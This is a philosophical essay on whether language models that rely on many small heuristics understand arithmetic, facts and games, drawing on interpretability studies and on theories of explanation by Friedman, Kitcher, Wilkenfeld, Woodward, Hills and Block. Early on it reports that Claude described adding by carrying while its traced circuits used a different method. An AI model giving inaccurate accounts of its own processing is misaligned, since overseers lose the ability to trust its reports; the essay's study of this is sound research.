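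Both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too, which means the neuron also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A neuron therefore can't detect a sum in a single step from the separate numbers, and the table entries are the step in between. Having a small table like this doesn't count against Claude, because adding by carrying needs the same table.

Kumar and colleagues worried about networks with one module for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. The last-digit table in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems less fragmented, because the model uses the same entry for sums in very different contexts. The researchers found the "6 plus 9" feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in academic references. The journal *Polymer* published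 volume 36 in 1995, and the model can predict the year by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began, which ends in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Improving an entry would presumably help with all the sums that use it.

Claude's description of how it added did not match the trace. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their diagram for that prompt showed the same estimate and last-digit table as before. According to the researchers, Claude learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, while its circuits for adding developed separately during training.

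Freeborn's third student can carry and can also say why carrying works. Claude can describe carrying correctly, and perhaps justify it, without using it. Its correct account of carrying is some evidence that it understands addition, whatever method it used to get 95. But the account is false as a description of how Claude itself adds, and we should not treat such accounts as evidence of how it computes its answers.

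### Rotation in larger models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) seems to contradict Nikankin and colleagues. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J (a 2021 model), Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The earlier paper also covered the first two models. GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right, compared with 23% of the additions in the earlier tests, which went up to 300 and prompted the model with only the sum.

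Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how the models represent numbers. In GPT-J, a straight line and four circles capture much of how the network's activity varies from one number to the next. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix. Nine values give a number's position on it, one for the line and two for each circle.

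Adding on the helix works like adding on the 113-hour clock. Take 36 plus 59. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each step is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The number 195 has the same position on this circle but a different one on the line.

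To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave the model a sum with a different first number, then inserted the fitted helix for the original number into its activity. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity, 6.13 for a general-purpose statistical summary (principal component analysis) and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. The order of processing in the network also fits the rotation account. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

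Most of the two papers' findings are compatible, although their titles contradict each other. The circle of 10 gives the last digit and the circle of 100 gives the approximate size, the same two things that Claude's paths compute. The Anthropic researchers described their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the rotation method. The neurons may match as well. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted combinations of waves to the inputs of 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and the fitted versions achieved roughly 75% of the real neurons' performance. A neuron whose input is a wave repeating every 5 numbers, and which fires only near the peak, is a remainder heuristic in the other paper's terms.

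How GPT-J combines two helices into one remains in dispute. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses trigonometric identities like those in the modular addition network, but they could not isolate that calculation. A large set of neurons, each covering some pairs of numbers, might combine the helices instead. In that case GPT-J would have a compact code for numbers and a bag of heuristics for combining them. The helix alone isn't enough evidence to choose between these possibilities, because the way a system represents numbers doesn't determine how it adds them.

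Other results also count against a single rule. The helix had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation could be "one method of an ensemble". The general-purpose summary of GPT-J's activity did better than the helix on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so these tasks may rely on structure that the helix doesn't capture. Some important features in Claude respond to sums that begin with 9 or with 95, which waves describe poorly. For one-step addition in these models, the evidence supports a mix of mechanisms that share an orderly representation of number. Nikankin and colleagues note that models which read one digit at a time might work differently, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect such models to need extra steps.

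### Facts as sums of clues

Arithmetic follows rules, but the location of the Colosseum is a fact that a model has to memorize. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that Pythia-2.8b, another model from 2023, does not simply read out a single stored entry when it recalls such a fact. They gave it prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and measured how much each component added to the score of every possible next word. For attention heads, they also separated the contribution from the subject ("The Colosseum") from the contribution from the relation ("is in the country of").

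When a model is asked which country the Colosseum is in, several of its parts contribute to the answer. Some attention heads use the subject and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome, whatever the question is. If the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country, a head of this kind still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads use the relation and raise the scores of many countries, with no preference for the right one. A third group uses both the subject and the relation, and the neuron layers mostly raise the scores of a wide range of countries. Italy gets the highest score because it is associated with the Colosseum and is also a country.

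Chughtai and colleagues call this additive, and illustrate it with the task of deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. A system could memorise which numbers are, or it could give a number 1 point if it is divisible by 2 and 1 point if it is divisible by 3, subtract 1.5, and answer yes if the result is above zero. The number 12 scores 0.5, while 4 and 9 both score −0.5 and 7 scores −1.5. Either test alone would give wrong answers, since 4 is divisible by 2 and 9 is divisible by 3, but the combined score gives the right answer for every whole number.

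The two tests in this example are partial rules, but together they form an exact and very short procedure, so "heuristics" need not be a criticism. A language model's partial rules are not guaranteed to combine so well, and in factual recall they combine less exactly. A wrong word that is somewhat related to both the subject and the relation can still score highly, and the researchers saw many such words among the model's top candidates.

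Chughtai and colleagues speculate that training favours this arrangement because several shallow mechanisms are easier for a model to learn than one that takes many steps in sequence. Small boosts to wrong answers also do little harm, provided that the right answer ends up well ahead. The researchers used a small set of hand-written facts and counted the model as correct if the answer was among its ten most probable words. Their preliminary results suggest that the heads attending to the relation depend more on the subject in larger models, so the neat separation may not hold there.

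The Anthropic researchers traced a similar fact, that Michael Jordan plays basketball, in a small model with 18 layers. They found one path to the answer from the words for playing a sport and another from the name. Suppressing either path strongly affected the score for "basketball" and affected the other path less, as expected if the two run in parallel.

The links between facts recalled in this way may run in only one direction. Models that have learned "A is B" often fail to produce "B is A", which is called the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues think their findings partly explain it. The mechanism they describe starts from a subject and extracts an attribute, so training on a statement in one direction strengthens that route without changing the reverse one. Someone who understands that A is the same thing as B can normally recall either from the other. The models' limitation comes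 from the direction in which each mechanism links facts, so it would remain even if there were only one mechanism.

### A board inside a game model

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on lists of moves with no pictures or descriptions of the board, and it learned to predict legal moves. A player has to know where each side's discs are to tell which moves are legal, so the researchers wanted to know whether the network keeps track of them.

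The main tool was a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activity. Nanda recounts in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the original study recovered the whole board with non-linear probes but not with linear ones, which only compute weighted sums. This matters because a more powerful probe might itself compute the board from other information in the network, while a linear probe has far less scope to do so.

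Later work found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify squares as black, white or empty. The network instead records each square relative to the player about to move, as mine, yours or empty, so black discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Linear probes trained on these categories recovered the board with near-perfect accuracy.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the stronger test is to change the internal board and see whether the model's predictions change to match. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, edited the network's activity along the directions that linear probes had identified. The model then predicted legal moves for the edited position with near-perfect success, even though the list of moves it had read was the same. Woodward's account of understanding requires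 this type of connection, in which the answers change correctly when one square is different.

Othello-GPT may have an internal board without having learned the game's rules in a compact form. In the summer of 2024, researchers studied how the network computes this board and found many independent decision rules, each confined to a small part of it. The network's record of a square often strengthened and then weakened from one layer to the next as different rules acted on it. The researchers could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside these rules, but their best guess was that the network uses a collection of independent heuristics.

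One reply to this finding is that a network's fixed depth limits how it can apply a rule. A person checking whether a move is legal can follow a line of discs to its end. A network with eight layers cannot repeat a step as often as a position requires, so it has to handle the cases in parallel. For one empty square and one direction, a legal move needs one or more opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. There are 960 such patterns across all squares, directions and line lengths, excluding moves to the four central squares, which are occupied from the start. A network that checked each pattern separately would look like a large collection of local rules, even though one rule generates all of them.

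So we can't tell from the number of local rules whether a short description exists. That depends on whether the rules for one corner of the board have the same form as the rules for the others. If they do, Othello-GPT repeats one heuristic many times, as the Pizza algorithm does. If each region has its own shortcuts and gaps, no short description exists. The word "independent" in the researchers' summary suggests the second possibility, but their work was an interim report and doesn't settle the question.

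Beckmann and Queloz describe this mixture with three tiers of understanding: having concepts, tracking the state of the world, and grasping principles that unify many facts. A model can reach the higher tiers and still use crude heuristics, so they recommend asking which mechanisms handle a given task and which tier those mechanisms reach. By this standard, Othello-GPT tracks the state of the board, but the evidence that it grasps the principle by which discs change colour is much weaker. Othello-GPT also shows that a bag of heuristics can produce something unified, because its local rules all contribute to one representation of the board, which the model uses to predict legal moves.

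### Redundancy and self-repair

Most of the mechanisms described so far contribute different things to an answer, so they are not redundant. Yet when Nikankin and colleagues removed a whole type of heuristic, the model still got about two thirds of the relevant sums right. They give two reasons. Some neurons of a given type do not respond to every sum they should, so removing them makes no difference to those sums. Several other types of heuristic also still favour the right answer.

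The second reason implies a margin of safety. Suppose four heuristics apply to a sum. Each gives 1 point to the right answer, and two of them also give 1 point to its closest rival, so the right answer leads by 4 points to 2. If we remove one of the two heuristics that support only the right answer, it still wins by 3 points to 2. If we remove both, the two answers tie. The model can therefore lose any one heuristic without making an error, even though no heuristic duplicates another.

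Chughtai and colleagues exclude exact duplication from their definition of additive recall. Two identical components make a model more confident in its answer without adding any information.

The rest of the network may also change its behaviour when a part is removed. For example, in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, certain attention heads complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" by copying "Mary" to the end. When researchers switched those heads off, other heads that normally contribute little took over the copying. The researchers called these backup heads. In other experiments, when an attention layer was removed, another layer partly compensated. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. It occurs even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might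 be expected to encourage backups because it switches off random parts of a network during training.

A small drop in accuracy after an ablation may mean that the component did little, that the correct answer was well ahead of the others, or that other components compensated. The 29-point average drop in the arithmetic experiments measures how the damaged network performs, so it may understate what the missing neurons contribute when the network is intact. Removing several components together, as in the second arithmetic experiment, gives a better estimate of their contribution because fewer components remain that could compensate.

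The tools can also hide repetition. The Anthropic researchers compared two versions of their substitute network on a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. When each feature covered a single layer, the trace contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. When features could span several layers, as in the version used for 36 + 59, the whole chain was reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter trace is easier to read, but the researchers warn that it can leave out real interactions, such as Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another from layer to layer. The few paths in the diagram of 36 + 59 may therefore represent a larger number of repeated steps in the model.

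## The ideal of parsimony and the argument it supports

Llama3-8B gets 97% of its additions right using thousands of neurons that each implement a simple rule. A student who adds by carrying needs only one procedure and a table of digit sums. Many philosophers of science would prefer the student's method even if the two were equally accurate, because it handles so many sums with so few rules. Einstein, whom Beckmann and Queloz quote, thought that science aims to derive as many facts as possible from as few assumptions as possible. Several theories of understanding include this ideal, and together they support a short argument that a system relying on a bag of heuristics does not understand.

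### Fewer facts to accept as given

Friedman's *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) starts with the example of boiling water. We learn that water consists of moving molecules held together by forces, and that heat makes them move fast enough to fly apart. This helps us understand the steam, but it isn't obvious why. Friedman argues that it can't be because we now expect the steam, since a falling barometer leads us to expect a storm without helping us understand it. It can't be because the explanation is familiar, either. Few of us understand refrigerators, though they are familiar, and physics often explains familiar things, such as reflected light, in terms of unfamiliar ones, such as electromagnetic waves.

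Friedman's own answer is that a good explanation leaves us with fewer brute facts, which we have to accept without explanation. The kinetic theory of gases treats a gas as molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From this, physicists can derive the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If that were all they could derive, he thinks, they would have swapped one brute fact for another and understood no more than before. But the same assumption also yields Graham's law, about how fast gases diffuse, and the amounts of heat that gases absorb, so one brute fact replaces three. The same laws of mechanics also cover Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies.

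For Friedman, understanding is therefore "global rather than local". The basic laws can be as strange as those of quantum mechanics, and nobody needs to understand why they hold, as long as there are fewer of them.

The difficulty is how to count laws. We can turn four laws into one by writing "and" between them, or split one law S into two by stating some consequence P of S and then adding "if P, then S". Friedman therefore counts two statements separately only when each is acceptable independently of the other, which means roughly that we could have good enough grounds for one that weren't also good enough for the other. Joining the four laws with "and" still leaves four, since the evidence for Kepler's laws is not evidence for Graham's. The split version of S still counts as one law, because our only reason to believe "if P, then S" may be that we believe S.

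With this he can define explanation. Let con(S) be the independently acceptable laws that follow from S, and let the size of a set be the smallest number of unsplittable laws equivalent to it. Then S explains a law in con(S) if

size(con(S) together with S) < size(con(S)).

Newtonian mechanics meets the condition because the laws of Boyle and Charles, Graham, Galileo and Kepler count as at least four by themselves, and as fewer once we add mechanics and derive them from it. The conjunction of the Boyle–Charles law and Graham's law fails because the count is two with or without it. Friedman then loosens the condition slightly, so that attaching an irrelevant law to a good explanation doesn't ruin it. But the whole definition rests on independent acceptability, and he admits he has nothing very illuminating to say about what that is.

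### Few patterns, used again and again

Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, also treats explanation as unification, but he counts patterns of argument where Friedman counts laws. *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier* (2008) describes such a pattern as an argument with blanks in it, instructions for filling the blanks, and a classification of which lines are premises and which follow from them. One of Kitcher's favourite patterns is common descent. Put simply, groups G and H share trait P because both descend from a species that had P and passed it on. The instructions restrict G and H to groups of organisms and P to heritable traits. Biologists can fill the same blanks with whales and bats, or with wheat and barley, and explain a different fact each time.

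The best collection of patterns derives as many accepted facts as possible from as few patterns as possible. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that they tightly limit which arguments fit them. Otherwise the best pattern would be "α, therefore α", where α may be any accepted statement, because it derives everything we believe, even though it explains none of it. To avoid this problem of spurious unification, Kitcher rejects a pattern if it could yield any conclusion at all once we relaxed its filling instructions. "α, because God wills α" fails this test because nothing in the pattern limits what α might be.

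Spurious unification is easy to commit when explaining language models. The explanation "The model gave this answer because training had made it the most probable next token" applies to any answer a language model gives, right or wrong, and would have applied equally well to the opposite answer. So a model isn't unified in Kitcher's sense just because one training objective lies behind all its behaviour.

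Kitcher's way of counting also makes the bag of heuristics look more unified. Llama3-8B used about 3,200 neurons for each arithmetic operation, but Nikankin and colleagues sorted most of the important ones into a handful of types. "The first number leaves remainder r on division by m" is one pattern, whatever r and m are. If we count patterns, as Kitcher does, Llama3-8B's method for addition is a few patterns filled in many ways, plus a step that adds up the votes. It is still less unified than carrying, but the gap is much smaller than if we counted neurons. A defender of parsimony can reply that a full description must also list which values of r and m the network uses, and Kitcher's count leaves out the length of that list.

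Critics also question whether the theory can account for the direction of explanation. Given the angle of the sun, we can derive the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, or the height from the shadow. Only the first derivation explains anything, because the shadow depends on the tower. Kitcher thinks his theory can recover this asymmetry, because patterns of derivation that run in the wrong direction unify less. His critics doubt that counting patterns could ever show which way dependence runs. If they are right, even a very economical system could miss part of what understanding involves.

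### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, takes the ideal from science and applies it to individual people. As a graduate student, Wilkenfeld knew someone who had memorised an entire proof about a system of logic so that he could write it out quickly in an exam, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten even one trivial line. An experienced logician remembers only the proof's main idea and the rules of the system, and knows how to fill in the rest.

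Wilkenfeld thinks that this state is what understanding is. His definition compares two people. The first understands an object better than the second, in a given context, to the extent that

- she has a representation of the object and a process for working with it,
- which together can generate more information about the object, of a kind useful in that context (including some information about what is relevant),
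- from a representation that is accurate and has a shorter description.

Wilkenfeld's definition sets no threshold for understanding. His six-year-old daughter understands why he came home late when he tells her that a meeting ran long. His wife, who has sat through such meetings, understands his lateness better because she can work out from the same sentence what probably delayed the meeting and how he felt. Wilkenfeld adds that he could drop the accuracy requirement if persuaded that false theories can provide understanding.

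For the length of a description he uses the sum introduced earlier, L(H) + L(D | H), the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed for whatever the rule leaves out or gets wrong. The modular addition task shows how large the savings can be. There are 12,769 sums, and each answer is one of 113 numbers. Picking one number out of 113 takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so a list of all the answers in a fixed order takes

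12,769 × 6.82 ≈ 87,000 bits.

The rule "add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more" has 62 characters, counting spaces. At 8 bits each that is 496 bits, and since the rule makes no mistakes, L(D | H) is zero. The list is about 175 times as long as the rule.

Partial regularities also save bits. If we notice only that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, we need to list 6,441 answers, which takes about 44,000 bits. If a bag of heuristics gets 95% of the sums right, marking the wrong answers takes about 3,700 bits and correcting them takes about 4,300 more. The bag therefore compresses the table if we can describe the heuristics in fewer than 79,000 bits.

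We can roughly estimate this for Llama3-8B. There are 90,601 additions of two numbers from 0 to 300, and a list of the answers would take about 836,000 bits. If it takes 50 bits to describe what each of the 3,200 neurons responds to and which answers it favours, the neurons take 160,000 bits. Correcting errors in 3% of the sums adds about 43,000, which brings the total to around a quarter of the length of the list. The figure of 50 bits is a guess, and a real neuron has thousands of weights, so the calculation shows only that a bag of heuristics can compress its subject substantially. The description is still far longer than the rule for carrying. If we could apply Wilkenfeld's scale here, Llama3-8B would rank above the memoriser and below the student who carries.

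Redundancy doesn't undermine understanding on this account. Wilkenfeld knows his multiplication table up to 12 by heart and can also work out any entry by repeated addition. He sees no reason to say that the memorised answers spoil his understanding of multiplication. The same would hold for the modular addition network halfway through training, when it had both a memorised table and the rotation rule.

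It is less clear whether the scale applies to machines. An obvious objection to Wilkenfeld is that some compression has nothing to do with understanding. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, someone could store a quick rule for that run and memorise everything else. Wilkenfeld replies that his account concerns what would help a person reconstruct the proof, and that hardly anyone would store it that way, though a computer might. This reply works only by leaving computers out. If the account included them, an ordinary file-compression program would seem to understand a little of every file it compresses. A compression test of understanding in machines therefore needs a further condition, such as Freeborn's requirement that the rule capture something stable about the target.

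### What counts as short

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The rule for modular addition took 496 bits in English, but in a programming language it is "(a+b)%113", which is 9 characters, or 72 bits. We could also invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the whole table.

Information theorists have a partial answer. If a translator from language B into language A takes c bits to state, then a description in A never needs to be more than c bits longer than the one in B:

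L_A(D) ≤ L_B(D) + c.

The number c doesn't depend on the data, so with enough data it becomes negligible. Wilkenfeld relies on this when he says that the choice of language makes little difference if the language is expressive enough and the data rich enough. The single-symbol trick also fails for something irregular, like a telephone directory, because a translator that could unpack the symbol would have to contain the directory.

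For a neural network, the corresponding choice is which operations are easy to perform. Rotation was a short solution for a transformer whose attention heads could multiply. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it couldn't multiply, the network they examined averaged its inputs and used the Pizza algorithm. Carrying is short to describe in English and easy with pencil and paper, where one can repeat a step as often as needed, but it may be awkward and lengthy to build in a network that has to produce its answer in one pass. Researchers who find no compact mechanism are judging by their own idea of compactness, and the network might still be using the shortest method available to it. The translator argument helps little here, since the tasks are small enough for c to matter.

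The shortest description of the data in hand may not be the one that understanding requires. Wilkenfeld considers 22 measurements that scatter around a quadratic curve. The quadratic needs 3 coefficients, plus 22 errors if we want to recover the measurements exactly. A tenth-degree curve needs only 11 coefficients and follows the points closely. He concedes that his account would favour the tenth-degree curve if we cared only about these 22 points. The quadratic is preferable because it predicts new measurements better. So a network that compressed its training set perfectly could still have learned the wrong regularity.

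Freeborn takes a test from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis (2015) that catches a problem we miss if we only measure a hypothesis's length. The hypothesis "addition modulo 113 works by subtracting 113 when necessary, and Paris is the capital of France" is short and true, but it is two hypotheses stuck together. Votsis asks whether evidence for one part of a hypothesis supports the others. In mechanics it does, since an accurate prediction about a planet supports the laws that we also use for gases, but evidence about sums doesn't support a claim about Paris. Votsis calls a theory "monstrous" when each of its parts is supported only by its own data. His test partly fills the gap that Friedman left when he could say little about independent acceptability.

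Freeborn applies the test to networks. The modular addition network was monstrous while it relied on memorised answers, because its response to one pair was unrelated to its response to any other. After it learned rotation, we could predict from its response to one pair how it would respond to the rest.

A bag of heuristics falls in between. Claude 3.5 Haiku's entry for "6 plus 9" is supported by every sum with those last digits, including the sums behind journal dates and astronomical tables. But evidence for that entry doesn't support the entry for "7 plus 8", and evidence for either doesn't show whether the model's estimates of size are any good. This test is severe, however, because a student who adds by carrying uses the same table of digit sums, and if she learned it by rote, each of its entries also stands alone. Only someone who can derive the table, say by counting, avoids the problem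 entirely. If partial monstrosity ruled out understanding, most people who can add would not understand addition.

### Explaining a network is a different matter

Kitcher's theory is also at issue in Prasetya's dispute with Erasmus and Brunet over whether neural networks are explainable. The dispute began in 2021, when Erasmus and colleagues argued that four standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks, however complicated they are. Prasetya objected that they had left out Kitcher's account, on which every network seems to need its own pattern of argument. The dispute is about our explanations of a network and doesn't settle what the network understands about its subject.

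The work on modular addition suggests that Prasetya's premise doesn't hold for every network. Nanda and colleagues explained their network's answers with a pattern in Kitcher's sense, an argument about angles with blanks for the modulus and the list of frequencies. The same argument applies to their other training runs once we fill in different frequencies. The pattern is looser for arithmetic in large language models, but researchers found the same kinds of heuristic in both Llama3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. Apparently we have to find out case by case whether a network admits a unifying explanation, which is also Freeborn's view.

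### Accounts that do not ask for compactness

Beckmann and Queloz think that the rotation circuit satisfies nearly every condition that philosophers have placed on explanatory understanding. It unifies many facts, as Friedman and Kitcher require; it compresses them, as Wilkenfeld requires; and it generalises. The theories mostly agree about such a clear case, so it can't help us choose between them. The theories disagree about bags of heuristics, because several of them don't require economy.

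Woodward's account, for example, requires correct answers to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It doesn't limit how many mechanisms a system may use to produce them. Even LOOK-UP, the table of observed falls, can answer one such question, since two of its entries show how much further an object would have fallen in three seconds than in two. It can't answer questions about times between its entries. PIECES, with its five straight-line rules, can answer those, at least up to five seconds.

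Neither of them can be used to work out how far the object would have fallen on the Moon. EQUATION can, because g is one of its variables. In two seconds an object falls about 3.2 metres on the Moon and 19.6 metres on Earth. On Woodward's account, the difference is which changes a system can follow. Compactness helps only because a short formula often makes its variables explicit. Llama3-8B's heuristics follow changes in either number within their range, so they amount to some understanding of addition. Outside that range the answers go wrong, and GPT-J's range is much smaller.

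Wilkenfeld would say that such an account is less of a rival to his own than it seems, because someone who grasps how one variable changes with another no longer has to remember pairs of values, and so has compressed them.

Alison Hills, whose view Wilkenfeld also discusses, identifies understanding with abilities to follow an explanation, construct one or modify it for another case. She distinguishes understanding from knowledge. In her example, a student learns from a good book why Napoleon was a great general. The student's history teacher, who is usually reliable, then says that Napoleon wasn't a great general, and the student ignores this. Hills thinks the student still understands why Napoleon was great, although the teacher's remark has undermined the student's claim to know it.

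By this standard, a mechanism's compactness is irrelevant. Neither Llama3-8B's arithmetic neurons nor the rotation circuit constructs explanations. Beckmann and Queloz credit the circuit with the abilities Hills has in mind because it generalises to new sums, which seems generous, since a pocket calculator does the same. A whole language model may do better than either. Claude can explain how carrying works, and the natural test would be to ask it to adapt the explanation, for instance to base 8. The experiments on 36 + 59 did not include such a test, and they would not have shown whether Claude's answer to it depended on a compact mechanism.

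Christoph Kelp and Kareem Khalifa tie understanding to knowledge. Roughly, Kelp measures someone's understanding by how close she comes to complete and well-connected knowledge of a subject, and Khalifa by how fully she grasps the relevant explanations and how far her grasp resembles scientific knowledge. Neither counts length against understanding. A person who learns a further correct connection moves closer to the ideal, even if she needs more memory to hold it. A bag of heuristics would fall short because its parts are unconnected or give wrong answers, not merely because it has many parts.

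These views raise their own problem for machines, since philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief. Chen and colleagues point out that it is controversial whether present AI systems believe anything, and suggest that representations with the right content could take the place of belief. Knowledge also requires more than getting the answer right by luck. The fourth student's estimate is sometimes only just close enough, and then we may hesitate to say that she knows the answer. A model that gets 97% of its sums right has a better claim to know them than one that gets 23% right, however each works internally.

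Knowledge can be well-connected without being economical, so "well-connected" is not just another name for unified. A taxi driver in an old city knows how each street joins the others, and if a bridge closes she can say at once which journeys will take longer. No rule generates the street plan, which grew up over centuries, so she has to know it street by street. She still seems to understand the city's layout as well as anyone can.

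A defender of compression can fairly reply that the driver's map is a short description of a lot of data, since in a city with 1,000 junctions she can use it to work out all 999,000 journeys from one junction to another. But the map compresses only the journeys, and is itself still a long list of particular facts. So if her case counts as unification, then unification requires the pieces to work together, however many there are, and doesn't require few principles. *Compressing Graphs*, a later paper, tries to keep both ideas by treating what a person understands as a network of connected items that can be compressed.

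### The argument against attribution

We can now state the argument that the ideal of parsimony supports.

1. To understand a subject, a system must grasp a structure that unifies it.
2. A bag of heuristics contains no such structure.
3. Therefore, a system that handles a subject by a bag of heuristics does not understand it.

Friedman and Kitcher hold a version of the first premise, but about science. Friedman counts the laws that the scientific community accepts, which has nothing to do with how a physicist's brain arrives at a prediction. A community could accept a handful of laws while its members used many different tricks to apply them. His theory supports the argument only if unity among the laws someone accepts requires unity in the mechanism that produces her answers. Friedman doesn't argue for that assumption, and it isn't obvious.

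Mitchell and Krakauer come closer to the argument as it stands. They describe the growth of human understanding as the development of highly compressed causal models, citing the path from Ptolemy's epicycles through Kepler's ellipses to Newton's gravity. They say language models have an unimaginable capacity for storing correlations, and can solve by correlation what people seem to solve with compressed concepts. But they apply the first premise only to human understanding, and are willing to say that enormous systems of correlations might be a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

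In a 2023 New York Times essay, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors contrasted programs like ChatGPT, which extract patterns from huge amounts of data, with the human mind, which works from small amounts of information and looks for explanations. Chomsky thinks a child's grammar is a system of principles that she builds from very little evidence. This commits him to something like the argument's first premise. He also thinks the programs lack such principles, which is close to the second premise.

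Matthieu Queloz treats the search for a parsimonious system as a hallmark of understanding the world. He and Beckmann draw on that work, and they also treat the search as a reason to trust what someone tells us. They still don't accept the conclusion that language models lack understanding altogether. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some of which unify a good deal, and they say that we should distinguish varieties of understanding.

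People support the second premise with evidence like that collected by Nikankin and colleagues. Beckmann and Queloz also mention critics who describe language models as combinations of heuristics or of ready-made program templates, and reply that a procedure fixed during training can still embody a grasp of structure, as rotation does, even if the model can't invent a new procedure for a new kind of problem.

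The argument depends mostly on the word "unifies", which can mean two things. It may mean that the parts of a subject are connected, so that the system uses them together and a change in one changes the others correctly. On this reading nearly everyone, including Woodward and Kelp, accepts the first premise, but the second premise is false of some bags of heuristics. Othello-GPT's many local rules maintain one internal board, and when researchers edited that board, the predicted moves changed to fit it. Claude's two paths jointly determine one answer. Freeborn's position also fits this reading, since he allows that local components can track genuine structure when they are coherently organised.

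Alternatively, "unifies" may mean that a few principles cover all the cases. The second premise is then much more plausible, though the figures above suggest that a bag of heuristics can be a poor compression and still be a compression. But the first premise becomes controversial. Woodward, Hills, Kelp and Khalifa have no reason to accept it. Even Wilkenfeld gives it only partial support, because a definition that ranks people from better to worse implies only that the system understands less than one with a short rule, not that it fails to understand. The argument looks strong if "unifies" is taken to mean connection in the first premise and economy in the second.

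The step to the conclusion also has a gap, because a system may handle one task by heuristics and have a general procedure for the same subject elsewhere. Language models contain some general procedures. One of them, the induction head, completes repeated sequences. If "Harry" came before "Potter" earlier in a text, then at the next "Harry" it raises the score of "Potter". It uses two attention heads, one that marks each token with the token before it and a later one that looks for a token marked with the current token. It works equally well for names and for random strings. Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as a principle that connects facts, but it is short and ignores content, unlike a shortcut for special cases. So if a model reaches one answer through a bag of heuristics, that is evidence about that answer but much weaker evidence about everything the model can do with the subject.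 Claude's explanation of carrying is a reason to take seriously the possibility of a separate general procedure, although nobody has shown that a compact mechanism produces the explanation.

A weaker argument survives these objections. If two systems cover the same cases equally well, the one that uses fewer principles understands the subject better. This fits Newton's advantage over Kepler and the case of the student who carries. To show that the other system doesn't understand at all, a defender of the original argument has to show that length is a defect in itself, apart from the errors that long and piecemeal methods tend to bring and the trouble they cause to minds with little memory. The clearest case would be a system that gives every right answer from a list, because mistakes could not then explain our reluctance to say that it understands.

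## Lookup tables and the size of a rulebook

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds a conversation by taking every reply from a list. The conversation lasts at most an hour, and the two parties take turns typing one sentence. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers with plenty of time and money writes out every conversation in which the second party's replies are sensible and records them all on tape. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might always answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

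The machine only searches the tape. When someone types sentence A, it finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence, B. When the person types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types the fourth sentence. Block also describes a tree version, which stores each shared opening once and branches where conversations diverge. The tree takes up much less room, but he says it is no more intelligent.

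The machine has a sensible reply to anything the other person could type, so it would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages with both. Block nevertheless says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He concludes that being able to converse sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

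Block thinks the machine isn't intelligent because its processing is too elementary. He compares it to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other, which may suggest that the problem is that the programmers did all the machine's thinking. But he adds that a tape produced by pure accident would be no better. He thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, and admits that he can't say much about what that is. He also imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information very differently, and thinks it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent. His argument therefore rules out one way of producing sensible replies but does not require any particular alternative, such as a compact mechanism.

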